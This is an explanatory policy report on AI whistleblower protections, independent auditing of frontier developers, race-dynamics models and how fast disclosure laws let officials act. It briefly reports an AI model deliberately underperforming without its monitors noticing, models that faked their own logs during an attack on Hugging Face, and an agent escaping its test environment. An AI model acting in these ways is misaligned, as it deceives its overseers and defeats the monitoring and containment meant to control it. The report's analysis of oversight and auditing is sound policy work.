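An employee would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. An engineer on $400,000 a year who spent 18 months out of work would receive $1.2 million in back pay before interest.

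LawAI considers the bill's protection for reporting dangers that break no law its most important feature. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, found that the bill already met most requirements of strong legislation, but proposed five groups of amendments. Their organisation, AIWI, wants an explicit ban on using confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage reports, modelled on the SEC rule that the OpenAI complaint relied on. It also wants courts to be able to intervene before a case ends, as California's can, and protection for employees who go public when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

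The bill has not become law. PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*, an unofficial tracker, still listed it as in a Senate committee in mid-2026. In June, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill in early December. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

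A whistleblower law would be more useful if a regulator existed to receive reports and act on them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three other federal proposals that would set up such a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

### Europe's broader rules

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws. The AI Act extended this protection to reports of breaches of the Act itself, with effect from 2 August 2026. Like California's general law, the directive covers reports of lawbreaking, but the AI Act broadens what people can report. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger may be breaking the law.

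The directive also covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants, former staff and, as LawAI points out, family members. Covering family members matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI and a company could punish one for what the other reported.

Europe also protects people who go public if they first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action, normally within three months. They can skip that step if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or achieve little.

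In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online tool where people who work with AI companies can report suspected breaches of EU AI rules, anonymously if they wish. An engineer in San Francisco could use it but would probably not be protected from dismissal. In the EU that protection comes from the employment law of individual countries, and California's law protects reports of breaches of American rules.

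The 2024 letter makes a convenient yardstick for the three regimes.

| What *A Right to Warn* asked for | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreements that silence staff about risks | Bars contracts that stop covered employees making protected reports | No contract can waive its protections | No contract can waive its protections |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts | Anonymous route inside large developers only | Does not require one | Confidential routes inside companies; anonymous reports to the AI Office |
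| Freedom to criticise openly | No | No | Not in general |
| Protection for going public as a last resort | No | No | Yes, on conditions |

SB 53 might not have stopped OpenAI's exit agreements. It forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting to officials or to colleagues with authority, and does not mention former employees. An agreement that allowed reports to the attorney general but banned public criticism for life would seem to comply.

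### What companies promise

Companies have gone further than the law in some respects. OpenAI answered the 2024 letter by pointing to an anonymous hotline it already had. Later that year it published its Raising Concerns Policy, which explains how staff can report a problem and states that their agreements do not stop them from going to government agencies.

Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements contained promises not to criticise the company, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised that such clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or disclosing that the clauses existed. It also gave staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously.

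Anthropic's promise covers public criticism, which SB 53 does not protect. But such a promise does not release staff from confidentiality, so an employee could say that a model was dangerous and still be unable to publish the test result that shows it. Companies can also change these policies, as they have changed many of their other safety commitments.

### Who has spoken up so far

There are no official figures on how often employees have used SB 53. From 1 January 2027 the attorney general must produce a yearly summary, anonymised and combined, of the employee reports he has reviewed. Smulison describes a survey from the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, as covering members of Congress and their views on the federal bill, so it cannot show whether AI staff feel safe to report.

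The disclosures that outsiders know about came mostly from people who resigned or talked to journalists. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, noted that earlier resignations had brought similar warnings, but this time important staff who still worked there publicly endorsed the view that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe.

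A few weeks later David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and published an essay in *The Atlantic*. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and called for safeguards like those of the nuclear industry, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Robinson had helped decide what OpenAI told the public, so his departure is particularly awkward for the company.

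Staff at Anthropic endorsed the warning without having to resign, which suggests that some of them feel fairly free to state an opinion. But opinions are easier to share than evidence, and these public warnings showed how worried insiders were while giving the public little to check.

Going to a newspaper is also the one route that neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects. Staff may choose it because they want the public to know, or because they doubt that an official would act. Many others may have reported to the attorney general or through their company's internal channel, where outsiders would not see it. The first yearly summary may give the number of reports, but a low number would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that staff had little to report or that they did not trust the channel.

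## Who checks that the disclosures are true?

An employee can expose a false safety claim only by noticing it and taking a personal risk, while outside auditors look for false claims as their job, even if no one has complained.

Suppose a company reports that, in its tests, its model gave no significant help with making a biological weapon. Readers learn only what the company says it found. Someone independent who reran the tests could confirm the result or discover that the claim was false. SB 53 penalizes materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the attorney general can act only if someone discovers that a statement is false.

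People use "audit" for two different jobs. One, similar to an accountant's audit, checks whether a company does what it says, such as running every test in its framework. The other, an evaluation, examines the model itself, for example by trying to get it to help with a weapon. A company with a weak framework could pass the first while selling a dangerous model.

### What an auditor could examine

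How much an auditor can establish about the invented sentence depends on what the company opens up.

| Access | What the auditor could establish | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the sentence contradicts the company's framework or earlier statements | Whether the company left anything out |
| Unredacted reports | Whether the redactions hide bad news | Whether the tests were any good |
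| Full test results | Whether "no significant help" is a fair summary, and which results staff discarded | Whether the model was trying |
| Staff | Who disagreed, and whether a deadline cut the testing short | What staff missed or are afraid to mention |
| The model | Whether different testers with different questions get the same answer | How the company uses the model, and whether it hides abilities |
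| Internal logs and training records | How the model behaved in ordinary work | Anything the company did not record |

Access to the model can also be partial. Customers use a version that refuses dangerous requests, so an auditor who tests only that version learns about its refusals but little about the model's underlying ability. To measure that ability, the auditor needs a version without safeguards, time to work with it, and preferably access to its chain of thought. Even that may not be enough, since OpenAI found that Astra could do badly on purpose without its monitors noticing.

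Logs are the best evidence of conduct, but there are too many to read them all. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks in three months and seriously misbehave in 20 of them. An auditor who reads a random 10,000 records has about an 18% chance of finding at least one of the 20. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 139,000.

Auditors therefore use AI to read logs, which costs money. METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article that Sen. Jerry McNerney's office reposted. The model METR used was an awkward choice because it came from the same family as the models that took part in the attack, which had faked some of their own logs.

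In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give evaluators such as METR a permanent place inside the company, with access like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor.

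### California regulates the auditors

In July 2025, a California Assembly committee proposed that SB 53 require developers to hire outside auditors every year to check whether they were following their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow, according to the bill analysis *SB 53* (2025) by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators later dropped the requirement.

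They also dropped some less conspicuous provisions. The July draft would have made companies publish how much time and access they gave outside testers before a release, whether those testers were independent, and what limits the company put on their speaking to the public or officials. It would also have protected outside assessors who took concerns to the attorney general. The final act only requires a large developer to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, so readers might not learn if a tester had only three days or was barred from discussing the work.

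When Newsom signed SB 53, Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, called it "a step forward" but wanted technically robust third-party evaluations, Fortune (2025) reported.

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two AI auditing laws, neither of which requires frontier developers to be audited. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared they would add to the patchwork of rules.

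AB 1405 regulates the people who do the audits. California must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the main conditions:

- Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it.
- They may not audit a company if a financial or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.
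- They must give the audited company a signed report.
- Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can investigate, strike the auditor off the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

An earlier draft barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version has no waiting period.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a more select group called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028 the state must publish criteria for choosing them, including expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a verifier take payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This does not stop a company from hiring a more lenient verifier the next year.

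Verifiers must report to the state and the legislature every year on their own methods, governance and funding, but the reports don't have to include what the verifiers found in anyone's model. McNerney's office called the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, which is the kind of audit accountants do. Verifiers under SB 813 must also be able to assess a model's risks, so they could do both kinds of assessment if a company asked.

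California will require independent audits of companies that run companion chatbots, but not of companies training models that might help to make a pathogen. The day after signing these laws, Newsom signed SB 1119, which makes companion chatbot companies undergo child safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

### What other governments ask for

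Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires audits. These start in 2028, up to a year before California has to open its register, so California's rules on auditor independence may come too late to affect the first audits in Illinois.

In the EU, companies that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks. There are exceptions, such as when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do it, so a public authority can choose the evaluator.

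The newest promises come from Washington. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
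2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire the auditor and form the internal team by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a meeting of the board committee by then. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the auditor will "monitor model safety". That sounds broader than checking controls, and an auditor will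 want the scope settled before signing the contract.

The deadlines are also in an odd order, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will presumably apply. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, so a company could meet every deadline by February without a completed audit.

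| Measure | Must AI companies have an audit? | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | The company, if it wants one | The public gets a summary of how far outsiders were involved |
| California, AB 1405 and SB 813 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | The company | The company |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | The company, if it wants one | The public gets a summary, as in California |
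| Illinois | Yes, every year from 2028 | The company | The public, with redactions |
| EU code of practice | Only companies that signed its safety chapter, with exceptions | The company | The AI Office; the public gets summaries where necessary |
| White House accord | No, the promise is voluntary | The company | A committee of the company's board |

The Carnegie study *Trust but Verify* treats this checking as unfinished. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people, methods and institutions that could test companies' claims. They also count the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the early choices that will shape the system for years. That detail also matters to auditors, who can do little to check a vague promise.

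Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence that a model has had proper safety testing before they allow its release. Under SB 53, California doesn't decide whether a model can be released, so it is unclear who would act on an auditor's negative findings unless they also showed a breach of the act.

### How far to trust a hired auditor

The usual argument for audits is an analogy with accounting. "Businesses would not work without audited financial statements," Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told a hearing on AB 1405, according to Citizen Portal. Audits have also exposed problems in software. In the 1980s, one found that American Airlines' booking system listed the airline's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive, and regulation followed.

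The analogy is not very reassuring. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, while earning large consulting fees from it. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. AI auditors face a similar conflict of interest, but no such board inspects them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an article about what its headline calls a giant loophole in the accord, asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careless auditors will undercut careful ones unless somebody sets rules. Both writers work in the business and would gain from rules that favour established firms, but they are probably right, since a company that wants only a certificate has every reason to buy the cheapest one.

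Qualified auditors are also scarce. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told the AB 1405 hearing that the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without them would "breed distrust". Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluation methods are falling behind too. These are good reasons to phase audits in, as the SB 53 draft did, but weaker reasons to require none, because few firms will train auditors if nobody has to buy audits.

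The field is so small that almost every expert has ties to someone. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant in that position might have to step aside. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics also attack some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk. Excluding everyone with either kind of tie might leave nobody who understands the models.

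Someone other than the company could choose the auditor. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves under government supervision. A company could not dismiss such a body for one unwelcome result, but the industry could still pressure it collectively, especially without government supervision.

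Leaks are easier to manage. An auditor may see weapons-related test results that terrorists would want, or training methods useful to rivals. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law that would bar evaluators from copying, keeping or disclosing confidential information but otherwise let them publish what they liked, including complaints about how the company treated them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the proposal. Evaluators would get unredacted reports, the company's most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions, then publish a review of the quality of the company's reasoning, the redactions, and any disagreement about the level of risk. No measure now in force goes that far. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed its tests.

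The harder objection is that an audit can make people feel safer than they are. An early draft of SB 813 would have written this risk into law. If a private body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Legislators removed the presumption, and the final text lets courts treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Customers and investors have no such guidance, and many will take "independently audited" to mean that someone has found the model safe, when the auditor may only have confirmed that the company followed its own procedures.

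### Unpaid eyes and hired ones

Hibbard and the 2016 petition relied on volunteers to find flaws in published designs. Nobody would appoint or pay the volunteers, so nobody could dismiss them. The new arrangements rely instead on a few specialists whom the company selects.

Unpaid observers are good at finding problems in systems that everyone can try. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter later confirmed it. The users needed only some photographs to test the tool, but they could not have tested a model that Twitter used privately.

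Publication does not guarantee that anyone will look. A serious flaw called Heartbleed remained for about two years in OpenSSL, free software that much of the internet used for encryption, although anyone could have read the code. Paying auditors to look is a fair answer to this problem. They can also read logs and question staff, which the public could not do with only a published design.

The two approaches work best together, since outsiders can criticise an auditor's reasoning only if they can read it. Anthropic's proposal would require evaluators to publish their reviews, and Illinois will require companies to publish redacted audit reports. Under the White House accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the public may learn only that an audit took place.

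## Is an AI race safer when rivals can see each other's progress?

Some theorists think a race to build powerful AI becomes more dangerous when the competitors know each other's progress. Anything a company publishes reaches its competitors, and they may respond by racing harder. An audit report that goes only to the company's board stays hidden from competitors as well as the public.

### A race in which safety costs speed

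*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each decides how much safety to give up for speed.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, or skill at building AI, drawn at random from between 0 and µ |
| µ | The highest possible capability; the larger it is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners |
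| s | The safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions) |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival winning, from 0 to 1 |

A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

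Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can gain by changing only its own, in three situations: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. They thought the first situation came close to describing AI research in 2013, when teams knew what money and knowledge they had but not how hard AI would be.

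### Two teams, three levels of knowledge

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and µ is 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and Team B has 1.2.

**Neither team knows its own or its rival's capability.** Each team chooses a safety level of s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1, which here gives 2 ÷ 2 = 1. Both take full precautions, A wins, and there is no disaster. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by about 0.005. It would also add a 0.01 risk of disaster to the half of races the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by the same 0.005, so the team gains nothing.

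**Each team knows its own capability.** The formula becomes s = c ÷ (en − e + 1), which here is c ÷ 2. A chooses a safety level of 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A still wins, now with a 25% chance of disaster. Weaker teams cut safety more because they expect to lose otherwise.

**Everyone knows everything.** If A took full precautions, it would score 0.5. B could beat that with any safety level below 0.7, and it would rather have a nearly 70% chance of success than let A win, which it values at zero. So A has to lower its safety, B lowers its own in response, and this continues until A's safety is down to 0.3, the gap between the two teams divided by e. To match A's score, B would then have to drop every precaution, which would guarantee a disaster, so B gives up. A wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

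A wins all three races, and the extra knowledge changes only how recklessly it races. If B's capability had been 0.4, though, the gap would have been 1.1, and A could have taken full precautions because B could not have caught up.

The next table averages over every capability the teams might have, using the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Risk if nobody knows | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if everyone knows |
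|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous mainly because evenly matched teams learn that they are evenly matched. In the first row, the two capabilities are less than 1 apart in three-quarters of races, and the leader cuts corners on safety in all of those. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether a small cut in safety would decide the race.

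The third row is an exception. When teams care less about losing and skill matters less, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only your own. In the last row, five teams take such large risks that more knowledge makes little difference.

### What the result depends on

In the model, the team with even the smallest lead is certain to win, which makes the race as competitive as possible. Safety work also always slows a team down, though in practice a company that understands its AI system better may build a better one. The race happens only once, and the teams cannot make agreements or punish anyone for breaking them.

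The model's most important assumption for disclosure laws is that only the teams are watching. It has no government that could stop a reckless team, no customers who might leave and no employees who might resign. Brin, Cascio and Hibbard wanted openness for the sake of people like these, so the model leaves out the benefit they hoped for and isolates a drawback they mostly ignored.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share information where enmity is low and keep it private where enmity is high. They added in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams need to make agreements.

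### How openness shrinks the lead

Sharing designs has a more direct effect, because it helps the teams that are behind. Bostrom argued that if everyone has the same algorithms or source code, teams differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. He imagined a developer that has its AI ready but needs six more months to work on controlling it. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a three-month lead has to choose between safety and winning.

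The same goes for safety measures that make an AI worse, for example by making it run a hundred times slower. A developer far ahead could accept that for a while. The more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will proceed without safeguards.

In the race between A and B, halving the gap from 0.3 to 0.15 raises the risk of disaster from 70% to 85%. But Bostrom also thought that a commitment to sharing could build goodwill, because teams that expect to share the benefits have less reason to hurry. Halving enmity to 0.5 while keeping the original gap lowers the risk from 70% to 40%. If openness halved both the gap and enmity, the effects would cancel and the risk would stay at 70%. Nobody knows which effect would be larger in practice.

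*Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of races between states, also suggests that publishing designs can add risk. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Published designs could help it catch up, while a published account of how a company tests its models would help much less.

### When seeing a rival makes things safer

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to build a dangerous military technology. In the model, revealing rivals' capabilities reduces competition between states that turn out to be far apart in capability, but the danger remains for states that turn out to be close.

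They also found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning by more. The race in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model is completely decisive. Whether the real race is too depends largely on how far one project could pull ahead, which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

The other reply is that rivals can bargain. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer when each state does better by keeping to it, which is true only in some circumstances.

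Suppose A and B agree to take full precautions. B will lose if it complies, but it can win by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.7. The agreement holds only if A would notice in time to respond. A therefore needs information about B's conduct, which is different from the information about B's capability that caused the original problem.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how AI companies might show this kind of conduct. Each company would log the chip-hours and purpose of its computing jobs and publish a breakdown. In the paper's example, a company racing ahead uses 66% of its computing to make AI more capable, and one that has slowed down uses 20%. The paper concludes that the basic version could not withstand companies determined to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Rivals would learn something about a company's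 strategy from the breakdown, but little about how good its models are.

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's answer

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and wanted a US government antitrust waiver so they could coordinate (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Competition law makes it risky for competitors to agree to hold back products, even for safety. Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to let evaluators work inside the company.

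Both companies also slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, and said this came "at a real competitive cost". In late November Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. Pausing was therefore still possible, though Bostrom had feared it might become impossible. Anthropic's delay was about a quarter as long as the six months in his example.

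On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that companies would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a small piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 41% has a loss of about 0.9, and one that always gives it 50% has a loss of about 0.69. Pachocki expected new transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7.

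Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, also published OpenAI's own figures. He admitted this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for accepting a real disadvantage.

Eight days later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted companies to prove they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and argued that without shared rules cautious companies would fall behind. But as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

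Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he doubted that loss alone could serve as a limit, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

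*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) uses OpenAI's models to illustrate this. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index of AI ability.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also thought companies could game the measure, and that a cap might push them towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. He proposed instead measuring a model's ability after all its training, whether it can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

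The two companies' numbers aren't comparable, because each measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If the first splits the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 180, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.67, which would put the second model past Pachocki's danger zone. Companies could avoid this by measuring loss per word on the same text, as long as nobody had trained on it.

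For now this reduces the harm that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts, because rivals can compare the shapes of the two curves but cannot tell who is ahead. A limit that applied equally to everyone would need comparable figures, which would show exactly how close the race was. An auditor inside each company, which Kaplan also wants, could avoid some of that disclosure by telling the other companies only whether the company was over the limit.

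### Safety practice or capability?

The three state laws mostly require companies to publish their safety practices, and they keep companies' reports about unreleased models confidential. Rivals therefore learn little about a model's abilities before its release, and after that they can try it for themselves. This is close to what Bostrom recommended, and it avoids most of the danger in the race model.

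Publishing safety practices can still intensify a race. A company that sees a rival loosen its safety framework has an excuse to loosen its own, and the companies have weakened far more of their existing commitments than they have strengthened. But publication also helps a company that wants to be careful, because it can point to rivals that are being careful too.

The bigger gap is that none of these laws would help rivals check whether a company had slowed down, because they don't require companies to break down their computing use or report a measure of ability that can be compared across companies. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's Lehane (September 2026) asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety rules. Those rules would need the kind of measure that Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about.

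The current thresholds may already be missing some advanced models. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10^26 operations. If that figure includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts, the law may not have required a transparency report for most of those models.

A government could collect capability figures in confidence and use them to verify a pause without revealing who was ahead. American companies might accept that, but a Chinese developer would have little reason to trust an American office's findings.

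## Would a warning come in time to act on it?

Even an accurate, confidential report to the right office does nothing unless someone there can still act on it. Yudkowsky doubted that people would have time, while Hibbard and Goertzel expected AI to improve gradually enough that they would. They had almost nothing to measure at the time. By the end of 2026, outsiders had an estimate of how fast one leading company was speeding up and could compare it with the deadlines in several laws.

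### Four steps, with deadlines for only one

Between a change in an AI and a response to it, four things have to happen:

1. Someone measures the change.
2. Someone with authority learns of it.
3. They decide what to do.
4. They do it.

The new laws mostly set time limits for telling the authorities.

| Rule | Time allowed to notice | Time allowed to tell |
|---|---|---|
| California, incidents | No limit | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
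| New York and Illinois, incidents (from 2027) | No limit | 72 hours |
| California, risks from internal use | The company chooses how often to test | Three months, or another reasonable schedule the company chooses |
| California, newly released models | Before release | The day of release |
| EU, large training runs | The company can predict the date | Two weeks |
| EU, serious incidents | No limit | "Without undue delay" |
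| California, yearly summary of incidents | Not applicable | Up to a year, sometimes more |

The laws' gaps on when a company must notice a problem are understandable, because no law can make a company discover something by a set date. But the three states could require companies to test their best internal models every month, and they have not.

The state laws also set no deadline for officials to decide or act. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, a process that takes longer than any of the deadlines above. Even SB 53, which moved quickly for a law, took effect nearly six months after Wiener announced the expanded bill.

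### What a late warning costs

Suppose some ability of a company's AI doubles every D days, and news of it takes L days to reach an official. By the time the news arrives, the ability has grown by a factor of 2^(L/D). If it doubles every 60 days and the news takes 90 days, that factor is about 2.8.

| Ability doubles every | After 15 days | After 90 days | After 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 1.1 | 1.7 | 8 |
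| 60 days | 1.2 | 2.8 | 68 |
| 7 days | 4 | 7,400 | about 5 quadrillion |

The three lags match California's deadline for incidents, its quarterly filings and its yearly summary.

The length of the jobs a model can do is one measure of ability that can sensibly double. METR measures it as the hours a skilled human would need for software tasks that the model completes about half the time. If a model manages eight-hour tasks and that length doubles every 60 days, the company may have a model that manages 23-hour tasks, or nearly three working days, by the time an official reads about the first model in a 90-day-old filing. A legislator who waited for the yearly summary would be reading about eight-hour tasks when the newest model could do tasks that take a person more than three months.

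These numbers are arithmetic, not forecasts, and they don't measure danger. A model that handles jobs three times as long isn't three times as likely to help someone make a pathogen. It might be useless for that on both dates, or become useful enough between them. The formula also holds D fixed, although the main worry is that D will shrink.

Nobody has reported an AI whose abilities double every week. That row illustrates a hard takeoff, and limits on chips and electricity would stop the growth long before it reached the last figure. Still, the row shows why faster reporting alone wouldn't make a disclosure law effective. Abilities would grow by a factor of about 1.3 within New York's 72-hour deadline, then by another factor of 380 during 60 days of deliberation.

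By the same formula, if officials need R days to learn of a change and act on it, the alarm must sound while the ability is still a factor of 2^(R/D) below the dangerous level. Suppose they learn of the change from a quarterly filing after 90 days, take 60 days to agree on an order and need 10 to enforce it, so R is 160 days. The alarm must then sound at about 40% of the dangerous level if the doubling time D is 120 days, or at about 16% if it is 60 days.

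Agreeing on the order beforehand would save officials 60 days, or one doubling at the faster pace. Cutting the notice from 90 days to 15 would save 75 days, or one and a quarter doublings. The two savings are almost the same, but legislators have concentrated on the notice.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best public evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusual access to the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing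 the data.

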